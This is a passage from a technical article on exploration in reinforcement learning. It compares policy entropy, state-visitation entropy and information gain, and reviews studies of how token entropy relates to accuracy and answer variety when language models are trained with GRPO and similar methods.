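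Verma now interprets low entropy alongside other measurements. If accuracy on held-out problems is rising and answers to the same question still earn different rewards, the model is concentrating on solutions that work. If accuracy has levelled off and the rewards have become identical, losing more entropy gains nothing. High entropy without improvement is also a problem, because the model is adding randomness in the wrong places. These rules come from one person's experiments, often with a single run per setting, but they show that a controller that measures only entropy leaves out useful information about accuracy and rewards.

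### Linking randomness to performance

Yan and colleagues build performance into the controller. Their method, Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation or GAGE, measures how close the agent is to the best possible result:

g = average reward / maximum reward

It counts only rewards for the goal itself, such as moving forward, and leaves out extras such as a penalty for large movements. GAGE drops the entropy bonus and sets a minimum standard deviation instead:

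σ ≥ σ_0 × (1 − g)

With σ_0 = 0.5, an agent that has achieved nothing must keep σ at 0.5 or more. At 80% of the maximum, it must keep σ at 0.1 or more, and at 100% the policy may become deterministic. A robot that settles into a poor solution early therefore stays noisy until it finds a better one, whereas a schedule would reduce the noise anyway.

For discrete actions, GAGE limits the difference between the highest and lowest logits, which guarantees every action a minimum probability. With 11 actions and a maximum difference of 3, for example, every action has a probability of at least about 0.5%. The maximum difference grows as g increases.

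GAGE with σ_0 = 0.5 solved all five robot tasks, including a humanoid cartwheel and a robot dog crossing a balance beam. PPO with its standard settings failed on them. Tuning the entropy coefficient helped PPO on four tasks but made no noticeable difference on the balance beam, where the dog learned to stand still and stopped exploring. GAGE did worse with σ_0 = 1 because the actions were too random.

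Yan and colleagues also replaced the automatic coefficient in soft actor-critic with GAGE and compared the two on 12 humanoid tasks. Final scores were similar on most tasks, but GAGE scored higher on three, including climbing stairs. On walking and running, GAGE reached the same score as the strongest baseline in 40% of the training steps.

The method needs to know the maximum reward, which is much easier to find for some tasks than for others. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with an estimate based on the best PPO score, GAGE worked with a wide range of estimates. But on four tasks, it failed to learn anything useful if the estimate was a quarter of that score or less, because the agent appeared to have reached its goal while still performing badly. An estimate ten times too high kept the agent noisy and reduced its performance.

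GAGE also depends on rewards frequent enough to show progress. If a robot receives a reward only at the end of a long maze, g stays at zero and σ stays high, but random movements may never reach the exit.

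## Why random actions may not reach new states

A high-entropy policy varies its individual actions, but an agent may need to take the same action many times in a row to reach a new state. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and can move one step left or right twenty times per episode. The only reward is twenty steps to the right, so the agent has to move right every time to reach it.

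A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability has the maximum entropy, 0.693 nats per step. If the reward requires twenty correct moves in a row, this policy reaches it on average once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 episodes, and it needs about 727,000 episodes for a 50% chance of reaching it at least once. Most of its moves cancel out, so after twenty moves it is on average 3.5 steps from the start and has visited only about seven positions.

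Another agent flips a coin at the start of each episode to choose a direction, then keeps moving that way. It reaches the reward in half of its episodes. Its first move has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the other nineteen have none, so the average is 0.035 nats per step. An ordinary policy network that observes its position can act this way by choosing a random direction at the starting position and moving away from that position on every later step.

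An entropy bonus doesn't solve the problem. Until the agent finds the reward, all actions look equally good, so the best policy under the bonus is the uniform one, which succeeds once in a million episodes.

### Committing to a plan

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) call the missing ability deep exploration, meaning exploration directed over several steps. An agent may have to take actions that bring no immediate reward or information, such as the first nineteen moves down the corridor, because they lead to a place where it can learn something.

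"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tests exploration on chains of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where there is a small reward, and a much larger reward lies at the right end. An agent is considered to have learned the best policy once it has completed 100 perfect episodes. If it explores only by adding random noise to its actions, this takes at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is more than a million for 31 states. Each algorithm was trained for 2,000 episodes, which is less than this minimum for chains of 22 or more states.

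Bootstrapped DQN builds on DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network. It gives the network several outputs, called heads, each with its own estimates. The heads start out different and disagree most about actions the agent has rarely tried. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends. If that head overestimates the value of going right, the agent goes right all the way.

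Once a head is chosen, this policy is deterministic, so its entropy is zero at every step. Osband and colleagues used ten heads for Atari games, so choosing a head adds at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of entropy to a whole episode.

A version that picked a new head at every step had the same network and the same disagreement between heads, but only the version that kept one head for the whole episode handled long chains.

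*Provable and Practical* (2023) later tested Bootstrapped DQN on the same kind of chain, with 20 runs per setting, and found that the method's performance dropped quickly as the chains grew longer. Another method, which draws its value estimates by adding noise to the network's training updates, held up much better.

Random actions are enough in many environments. Osband and colleagues point out that in many Atari games, small rewards always lie along the best route, so an agent that finds one by chance is already heading the right way. On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration, but its peak scores were about the same.

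### Directed and undirected exploration

The distinction between random and purposeful exploration predates deep learning. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller proposed steering an agent towards unknown regions instead of relying on random actions, which can work badly when mistakes are penalized. *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992) then divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones.

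Undirected methods choose exploratory actions at random and use no knowledge about exploration itself, such as how often the agent has tried each action. Directed methods use such knowledge to send the agent to states that it has rarely visited or expects to learn more from. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies epsilon-greedy exploration and softmax choices based on estimated values as undirected. An entropy bonus is also undirected, because the best policy under the bonus is a softmax of estimated values.

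Remembering past attempts can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs to succeed in the corridor. Suppose a wrong move now ends the episode, and the correct moves are an arbitrary mix of left and right. The agent that commits to one direction always fails, and the uniform policy still succeeds about once in a million episodes. An agent that remembers what it has tried can repeat the moves that worked, then try an untested move at the first point where it doesn't know the correct one. Each failure rules out one wrong move, so this agent needs at most 21 episodes.

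### Exploring without randomness

Upper confidence bound methods, or UCB, explore without any randomness in the choice of action. The best-known version gives each action the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that action. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them.

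The diner has had 600 good meals in 1,000 visits to the familiar restaurant and three in five visits to the new one. The familiar restaurant scores 0.72 and the new one 2.26, so the diner goes to the new one, whereas an entropy bonus treats the two alike.

Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that the regret of this UCB rule grows only with the logarithm of time. If one restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time and another 80%, a diner who follows the rule misses, on average, at most about 370 good meals in 10,000 evenings and 554 in a million. A diner who chooses by tossing a coin misses an average of 1,000 in 10,000 evenings and 100,000 in a million.

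Given its history, the UCB agent's next choice is certain, apart from ties. Its policy entropy would therefore be zero throughout, even though it explores almost as efficiently as any method can.

A standard policy-gradient agent can't copy this directly, because its network usually receives the current state but no record of past attempts. Without randomness, it would take the same action every time it returned to a state, at least until the next update. Optimistic methods such as UCB are also hard to extend to large environments. Osband and colleagues noted in 2016 that, outside some deterministic problems, the efficient versions required too much computation.

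In a driving experiment by Zhang and colleagues, lower entropy went with better exploration. An agent guided by a rule-based driver lost entropy faster than plain soft actor-critic, but only the guided agent escaped from behind slow vehicles. It also earned a higher average total reward than the rule-based driver, 44.9 against 24.7.

Part of the fall in entropy came from the method, which penalized the policy for moving away from a version of the rule-based driver. This version chose the driver's preferred action 90% of the time and split the remaining 10% among the other eight actions, so its entropy was only 0.53 nats. The penalty's weight was 200 times the entropy coefficient.

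The second component of the guidance gave the agent 200 recorded episodes of the rule-based driver overtaking. The table shows the effect of each component.

| Agent | Escaped | Average total reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| With the penalty only | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| With the recorded episodes only | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| With both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |

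Training succeeded with the recorded episodes because they contained the manoeuvre that random actions had not found. Making the policy act more like the rule-based driver was not enough by itself.

The comparison may be unfair to soft actor-critic. Zhang and colleagues set its target entropy to −1, but the entropy of a policy with nine discrete actions can't be negative. If their program used the standard update, the entropy coefficient could only shrink, because entropy was always above the target.

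### When action entropy measures uncertainty

Under Thompson sampling, the entropy of the agent's actions equals its uncertainty about which action is best. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's possible reward rates and updates it after every result. To choose, it draws one rate for each action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest rate. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given everything the agent has seen.

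Suppose the diner knows that the familiar restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time and initially considers every possible rate for the new restaurant equally likely. The table shows how the diner's choices change if 80% of the new restaurant's meals are good.

| Visits to the new restaurant | Probability that it is better | Entropy of the diner's choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.673 |
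| 10 | 88% | 0.365 |
| 50 | 99.8% | 0.012 |

Entropy falls here only because the diner has learned something, and it rises again if a run of bad meals makes the best choice less clear. An engineer could read the entropy curve as a measure of how much the agent still has to learn.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that this entropy also limits the regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret after T choices is at most

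√(½ × |A| × H(A*) × T)

where |A| is the number of actions and H(A*) is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. The proof compares what the agent loses at each step with what it learns. They show that the square of the expected loss is never more than |A|/2 times the expected reduction in H(A*). The agent can therefore lose a lot only when it also learns a lot, and in total it can't learn more than the uncertainty it started with.

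For ten actions and 10,000 choices, an agent with no idea which action is best has H(A*) = 2.303, and the limit is 339. If it starts 95% sure of one action and considers the other nine equally likely, H(A*) is 0.308 and the limit drops to 124.

Action entropy matches an agent's uncertainty in single decisions. In longer tasks, an agent has to sample one set of beliefs and act on it for a whole episode, as bootstrapped DQN approximately does. Its uncertainty then determines which plan it chooses, and action entropy at each step is close to zero even when the agent knows very little.

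### Why an entropy bonus lacks this property

The best policy under an entropy bonus assigns a probability to each action. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that these probabilities generally have no close relationship to the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, because the bonus does not depend on how reliable the reward estimates are.

In their example, one of ten actions is unknown and pays either 2 or −2, while the other nine pay about 1. Thompson sampling chooses the unknown action half the time and the best of the others otherwise, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. With α = 1, the best policy under an entropy bonus has more than three times that entropy, 2.28 nats, but chooses the unknown action, the only informative one, just 4% of the time.

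O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the expected regret for several methods, averaged over the two possibilities. The best possible agent is deterministic and tries the unknown action first. It loses nothing if the action pays 2 and loses 3 once if it pays −2, so its average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling has a regret of 2, because it sometimes waits a few rounds before trying the unknown action. The regret of soft Q-learning, which uses an entropy bonus, grows with the number of actions even with the best value of α.

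They also tested a harder version of the corridor, called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and falls one row at each step while moving left or right. The only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, and every move to the right carries a small penalty. A grid with 20 rows requires about 20 consecutive correct moves, and the penalties discourage the agent from making them. Thompson sampling performed well on larger grids, while soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar when neural networks replaced exact tables of values.

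K-learning fixes much of the problem with a small change. It keeps the softmax policy but adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, which shrinks in proportion to the number of times the agent has tried that action. It also adjusts α on a schedule. Its regret is at most 2.2 in the example with one unknown action, and it performed about as well as Thompson sampling on large DeepSea grids. As α approaches zero, K-learning chooses the unknown action with certainty, whereas soft Q-learning almost never chooses it. A random policy can explore well, but the agent also needs to track which of its estimates are uncertain.

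### Measuring which states the agent visits

If the aim is to reach new places, an obvious alternative is to measure the places. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, studied an agent that has no reward and tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. They first define how often a policy visits each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in state s at step t)

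The factor (1 − γ) makes these frequencies add up to 1. State-visitation entropy is then

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

In the corridor, if the positions after each of the twenty moves are weighted equally, the uniform policy has a state-visitation entropy of 2.58 nats, equivalent to visiting about 13 positions equally often. The agent that flips one coin has 3.69 nats, equivalent to visiting all 40 positions other than the start equally often. State-visitation entropy therefore ranks the two agents correctly, while policy entropy reverses their order.

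State-visitation entropy is harder to maximise than policy entropy because averaging two good policies can give a worse one. Suppose an agent makes two choices and ends in one of three rooms, and it can reach the middle room after either first choice. A policy that usually goes left first can reach each room a third of the time, and so can its mirror image, which usually goes right first. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a policy that reaches each outer room 37.5% of the time and the middle room only 25%.

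Hazan and colleagues avoid this by mixing whole policies instead of averaging probabilities. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy from a collection and follows it throughout, which is the same trick as flipping one coin in the corridor. Their algorithm builds the collection step by step:

- It estimates how often the current mixture visits each state.
- It gives each state a reward that is roughly −ln d(s), so rarely visited states pay more.
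- It trains a new policy to collect this reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

They prove that this comes close to the highest possible state-visitation entropy if the agent can estimate the visit frequencies and solve each intermediate reward problem.

The difficult part is estimating how often the policy visits each state. A program can count visits in a corridor, but a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so counting doesn't work. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) estimates the entropy from the distances between neighbouring states, as with the sampled actions of a diffusion policy. Its method, MEPOL, needs no model of the environment or of the visit frequencies. MEPOL learned to cover two small continuous environments evenly and did much better than the algorithm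 of Hazan and colleagues on one of them. Starting from a MEPOL policy also helped a standard algorithm learn a range of robot tasks. Like the entropy of a continuous action, the estimate depends on units, so measuring one joint in degrees instead of radians makes its movements look about 57 times as large.

There is also evidence that wide coverage helps an agent learn. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes 6,750 training runs on data from six environments. Each run used a fixed set of recorded experience, so the learner could not explore for itself. Coverage was the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, relative to a reference set. Algorithms from the DQN family needed high coverage to find a good policy. Imitating the recorded behaviour worked well when the recorded agent had earned high rewards.

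### When random actions reduce coverage

High action entropy and even coverage of states can conflict. Mutti and Restelli (2019), in *An Intrinsically-Motivated Approach for Learning Highly Exploring and Fast Mixing Policies*, looked for policies that visit all states evenly and found that the best ones might be deterministic. A deterministic policy is a drawback if its data will later be used to train another policy, because that training requires data on what each action does in each state. They therefore required every action to have a minimum probability.

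They found that this requirement competes with coverage, and that too much pressure to vary actions can limit state-visitation entropy. It can even reduce the variety of actions tried in some states, since an agent that rarely reaches a state rarely tries any action there. They illustrate the conflict with a chain problem, and the corridor example shows roughly how large it can be. Suppose the agent chooses its direction with one coin flip but then goes the wrong way with some fixed probability on each of the other nineteen moves.

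| Chance of a wrong move | Entropy per step (nats) | Episodes that reach the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.035 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.223 | 18.9% |
| 10% | 0.343 | 6.8% |
| 25% | 0.569 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0001% |

Every increase in entropy makes the far end of the corridor harder to reach. The entropy bonus may still help in another way, such as by smoothing the objective, as Ahmed and colleagues found in their grid world.

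### Covering states without learning anything

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give a three-state example in which an agent maximises state-visitation entropy but learns nothing about its environment.

The agent begins in a start state and has two actions, TEST and RANDOM. It is in one of two possible worlds but doesn't know which. TEST always leads to state 0 in the first world and to state 1 in the second, so taking it once reveals which world the agent is in. RANDOM leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability in both worlds. After either action, the agent stays in the state it reached forever.

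With γ = 0.9, always choosing TEST gives a state-visitation entropy of 0.325 nats in either world, because the agent always ends in the same place. Always choosing RANDOM gives 0.949 nats, the highest possible value. An agent that maximises this entropy therefore never chooses TEST. Its experience looks the same in both worlds, so it can only guess which one it is in.

The measure goes wrong because it counts variety across many possible runs. In any single run, the agent sees the start and one other state whichever action it takes. Choosing RANDOM makes the second state unpredictable, but the agent already knew that RANDOM has this effect. Policy entropy does better in this case because a policy that chooses evenly between the two actions tests half the time.

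Viteri and colleagues calculate the entropy separately in each world. If they had averaged the visits over both worlds first, the two actions would tie, and the agent would still have no reason to test. The result concerns a single run by an agent that already follows the best policy for the measure. An agent that is still learning and can restart many times may well try TEST along the way.

The same weakness affects some other popular exploration rewards. In a second example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits. A reward for surprising observations is higher for playing with the display, although the agent already knows exactly how random the digits are. A reward for rarely seen observations is also higher for the display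 if the scoring period is long enough.

Rewarding the agent for the information it gains about the world avoids these traps in the examples, but the agent's choices depend on how the reward measures that information. Viteri and colleagues describe a choice between learning four unknown facts at once and learning three of them one at a time. A reward for the total reduction in uncertainty favours learning all four. Two earlier rewards, which add up how far the agent's beliefs move at each step, favour learning three when γ is at least 0.9, because the three smaller movements add up to more than the single large one.

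### Randomness, coverage and information

The three quantities can differ in the corridor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a reward at the right end. Reaching the end would tell it whether the reward exists, which is 0.693 nats of information. The table compares the uniform policy, the single coin flip, and a policy that always goes right.

| Measure (nats) | Uniform policy | One coin flip | Always right |
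|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy per step | 0.693 | 0.035 | 0 |
| State-visitation entropy | 2.58 | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| Expected information about the reward, per episode | 0.0000007 | 0.347 | 0.693 |

Each measure ranks a different policy first. Policy entropy measures how unpredictable the next action is. State-visitation entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits, so it is highest for the coin flip, which covers both halves of the corridor. Information gained depends on what the agent doesn't yet know. If the question were whether a reward exists at the left end, the policy that always goes right would gain no information, but its policy entropy and state-visitation entropy would stay the same.

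Coverage also depends on the environment. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that never opens doors. This policy explores a building thoroughly if all the doors are open and stays in one room if they are closed.

The more informative measures are harder to calculate. Policy entropy can be calculated directly from the network's output, while state-visitation entropy requires a sample of visited states and a sensible way to compare them. Calculating the information gained requires listing the possible environments in advance and giving each a probability, which is easy for a corridor with one unknown reward but rarely possible for a robot or a video game.

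## Whether token entropy tracks the variety of correct answers

A language model does the equivalent of reaching a new state when it finds a correct answer that it rarely or never wrote before. Token entropy doesn't measure this, because it averages over single tokens and ignores whether the answer is right. It can still serve as a proxy if models with higher token entropy also find a wider range of correct answers.

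There are reasons to expect token entropy to track the variety of correct answers. Cheng and colleagues found higher entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", at points where a model checks or corrects its work, and alongside rare solutions during training. An answer can branch at such points, but the branch can lead to a mistake as easily as to a new solution.

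### A curve that predicts scores

Cui and colleagues fitted a formula that links entropy to test scores:

score = −a × e^H + b

H is the average token entropy on a random batch of training questions, and the score is accuracy on separate problems. The researchers trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or code, without an entropy bonus or a penalty on drift. They tested each model after every four rounds of collecting answers and fitted a and b to the results. These two coefficients were enough to fit a curve of more than 200 points.

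Under the formula, the score rises linearly as the effective number of tokens, e^H, falls towards 1. At zero entropy the score is b − a, which Cui and colleagues call the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 20% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 35% at 0.2 nats. Then a is 0.351, b is 0.779, and the ceiling is 42.8%, however long training continues.

Cui and colleagues used the formula to predict later scores from the first 36 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. They also found that a and b change steadily with the logarithm of model size, so small models can help predict the scores of larger ones.

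A good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in score, because both change quickly at first and then level off. In the first third of training, 94% of the models' entropy loss and 93% of their gain in score occurred. Another quantity with the same timing could fit about as well. The exponential shape also matters little at low entropy, where e^H is close to 1 + H. In the example, a straight line through the same two points would give a ceiling of 45%.

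The score on the curve is also highest when entropy is lowest, the opposite of what we would expect if entropy measured useful exploration. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a trade in which the model gives up entropy for reward until it has none left. But their KL-Cov method kept entropy far above GRPO's and still scored higher, while GRPO's curve would predict a lower score at that entropy. The formula's coefficients apply only to runs in which nobody controls entropy.

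### Entropy over a whole training run

Petrenko and colleagues compared many runs and found a relationship in the other direction. They added up each model's entropy up to each checkpoint, and higher totals went with higher test accuracy. The trend was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME.

The final results depend heavily on the task. The table gives the change in entropy from the starting model to the best checkpoint and the percentage of tasks solved, both averaged over three runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. The AppWorld scores are for the normal test tasks.

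| Method | AppWorld: entropy change | AppWorld: score | AIME 2024: entropy change | AIME 2024: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −36% | 77 | +28% | 53 |
| GRPO | −57% | 67 | +40% | 51 |
| REPO-R | +7% | 73 | +117% | 49 |
| ADAPO | +102% | 78 | +198% | 46 |
| DAPO | +298% | 73 | +519% | 43 |

On AIME, the score falls with every increase in entropy. On AppWorld, GRPO lost the most entropy of these five and scored lowest, but RLOO lost a third of its entropy and had the second-highest score. Across all eight methods that Petrenko and colleagues tested on AppWorld, the rank correlation between entropy change and the normal test score is 0.66 for this model and 0.77 for one with 8 billion parameters. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

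Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the makers of the Qwen3 models had already optimised them heavily for problems like AIME, so further training mainly sharpened solutions the models already knew. AppWorld, by contrast, required them to discover new abilities. The AIME runs also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which may penalise a model that takes an indirect route to its answer.

The starting model matters too. Qwen3 models solved under 10% of AppWorld's normal test tasks before training, while the older 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved nearly 40%. With Qwen2.5, four methods finished within three points of each other. RLOO lost entropy quickly with that model, while LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, did not. With Qwen3 it was the other way round.

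GRPO's collapsed models did poorly on a second task, and this result is harder to dismiss because the researchers measured entropy before training on that task began. But the methods differ in more than the entropy of the models they produce, so those other differences may explain part of the gap.

Entropy can also help predict whether reinforcement learning will work. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* examines programming models that received between 1 and 5.8 epochs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, more SFT led to worse results after GRPO, and the best pass@10 dropped from 80.6% to 48.1%. The final result had a correlation of +0.69 with entropy before GRPO and −0.75 with single-attempt accuracy before GRPO, so the models that were most accurate beforehand tended to end up worst.

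The study's proposed explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers earn the same reward. For groups of eight, the study sets the danger threshold at a success rate of 8.3%, at which half of all groups contain no correct answer. The success rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed at least 4.2 times the threshold, and GRPO improved the model from every starting point. Low entropy before training is therefore a warning mainly for models that rarely succeed.

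### Variety follows entropy, but scores often don't

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares entropy with both the variety and the accuracy of answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and many of its variants, then sampled 64 answers to each test question. The variety of the answers followed entropy closely during training. The table gives the rank correlation between entropy and two scores.

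| Test | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics and science) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On the first five tests, which resemble the model's training data, entropy is only weakly related to accuracy except on AIME 2024. It is more closely related to pass@64, which measures whether at least one of 64 attempts is correct. On the last two tests, this relationship also disappears. GRPO raised the programming score from 3.6% to 12.4% while entropy fell to 0.018 nats. A higher upper clipping limit kept entropy at 0.539 nats, but the programming score reached only 5.9%.

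Final results for seven of the methods show the same thing. The scores are averages over the first five tests.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| Training without tokens from below-average answers | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
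| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Training without tokens from above-average answers | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 60 across the trained models, while accuracy varies by only 3.1 points. Pass@64 is lowest for the two models with almost no entropy, but it stops improving above about 0.2 nats of entropy.

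The adaptive bonus held entropy near the untrained model's level of 0.366 nats while accuracy more than doubled, which is evidence against a strict tradeoff between entropy and accuracy.

Several features of training changed how much entropy the model lost:

- Repeated updates: going from one update per batch to four cut final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. Training reward rose, but test accuracy rose by less than a point and pass@64 fell by 3.1 points, which suggests overfitting.
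- Clipping: removing both limits left more entropy than the usual limits (0.067 nats) and almost the same accuracy. Loosening only the lower limit, from 0.8 to 0.72, reduced entropy to 0.016 nats and pass@64 to 67.8%. Tightening it to 0.88 raised entropy to 0.047 nats, but pass@64 still fell, to 69.4%.
- Data variety: smaller training sets led to lower entropy. Sets that the researchers chose with a clustering algorithm, and expected to be less varied, led to lower entropy than random sets of the same size in all but one case. Yet a model that trained on only 616 questions did about as well as one that trained on all 17,000.

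The two extreme rows of the table show that above-average answers drive the loss, because reinforcing them mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. A version of GRPO that adjusts the weight on above-average answers to hold entropy near 0.2 nats was the most accurate of the methods compared, at 45.7%.

As entropy fell, the model also became overconfident. Before training, it usually gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy coefficient, which rewards certainty, made the overconfidence worse, and a positive one reduced it.

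### Higher accuracy with fewer problems solved

Accuracy per attempt and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average accuracy is 26%, and its average pass@64 is 86%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and cuts the second to 0.2%, average accuracy rises to 48%, but average pass@64 falls to 56%.

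Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, they concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model better at sampling reasoning paths it could already reach, and that it can reduce the number of problems the model solves given many attempts.

The Qwen2.5-Math-7B results partly agree. After GRPO with four updates per batch, pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on MATH500 and from 60.3% to 55.5% on Minerva. It rose from 33.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems but the same weight in the average as each other test. The narrowing appears mostly on tests where, before GRPO, the model could already find most of the answers it would ever find.

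### Splitting entropy by outcome and strategy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* offers a way to separate useful variety from the rest. It starts from the sequence entropy of the model's answers to one question. If the model is right with probability p, then

sequence entropy = H_b(p) + (1 − p) × H_wrong + p × H_right

where H_b(p) is the entropy of the outcome, right or wrong, and the other terms are the entropy among wrong answers and among right ones. The formula is exact as long as the checking program always gives the same answer the same reward. The entropy among right answers then splits again:

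H_right = entropy of the choice of strategy + average entropy within a strategy

A strategy is the main mathematical idea of a solution. Solutions that share a strategy vary in wording and the order of steps. The full version also has separate terms for answers that reach the right result through faulty reasoning.

The next table applies the formula to a made-up model. Its wrong answers are spread evenly over 1,000 possibilities, and its right answers evenly over some number of strategies, each with some number of wordings.

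| | Right answers | Strategies | Wordings per strategy | Sequence entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2 | 10 | 6.02 |
| After training, both strategies kept | 80% | 2 | 10 | 4.28 |
| After training, one strategy lost | 80% | 1 | 20 | 4.28 |

Entropy falls in both trained models because they make fewer mistakes. The two models have the same entropy, although one has lost half of its strategies.

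Average token entropy is p times the average for right answers plus (1 − p) times the average for wrong ones, where p is the fraction of answers that are right. If right answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.26 to 0.22 nats, even if the model's choices within each kind of answer stay just as varied.

### Six methods at two sizes

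The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, one run each, on the same 8,000 problems. Besides GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, they tested EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust the advantages, and GTPO, which limits the entropy gained from penalising confident wrong answers. Several times during training, they sampled answers to the same 200 questions. One model judged whether the reasoning was sound, and they grouped the correct answers by strategy and had people check the grouping.

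The table shows the results for the larger model on MATH500. The first score comes from always taking the most likely token. The last column is the effective number of strategies (e raised to the entropy of the choice of strategy) as a percentage of the untrained model's.

| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
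| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov, before its failure | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every method lost some strategies, and none raised pass@64 above the untrained model's level. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training. It was still about as accurate as GRPO, and the smaller GTPO model's accuracy rose from 48.6% before training to 61.0%. But GTPO kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes.

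Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 models compared. Hard questions could produce both more mistakes and more uncertainty, so the researchers also compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models. A method can therefore keep average entropy high by preserving uncertainty in wrong answers.

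In these runs, the covariance rule correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. In wrong answers, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 18% in right answers. GTPO's figure for wrong answers is inflated because ties made its top group much larger than 1%. The pattern supports the earlier arithmetic suggesting that Clip-Cov mostly protects unlikely tokens in wrong answers.

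Models that kept more of their strategies tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). For the five methods with both scores at 7 billion parameters, ranking the models by strategies kept gave the same order as ranking them by pass@64. For six smaller models, the rank correlation was 0.81. In the five larger models, the ranking by strategies kept had no correlation with accuracy.

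This is weak evidence that variety of strategies causes better coverage. Two rankings of five methods would match by chance once in 120 times, each method was run once, and several gaps in pass@64 amount to only a few of the 500 problems. The researchers call the association exploratory. They did not measure the variety within each strategy, so they could not test the whole decomposition.

### Entropy that ignores the question

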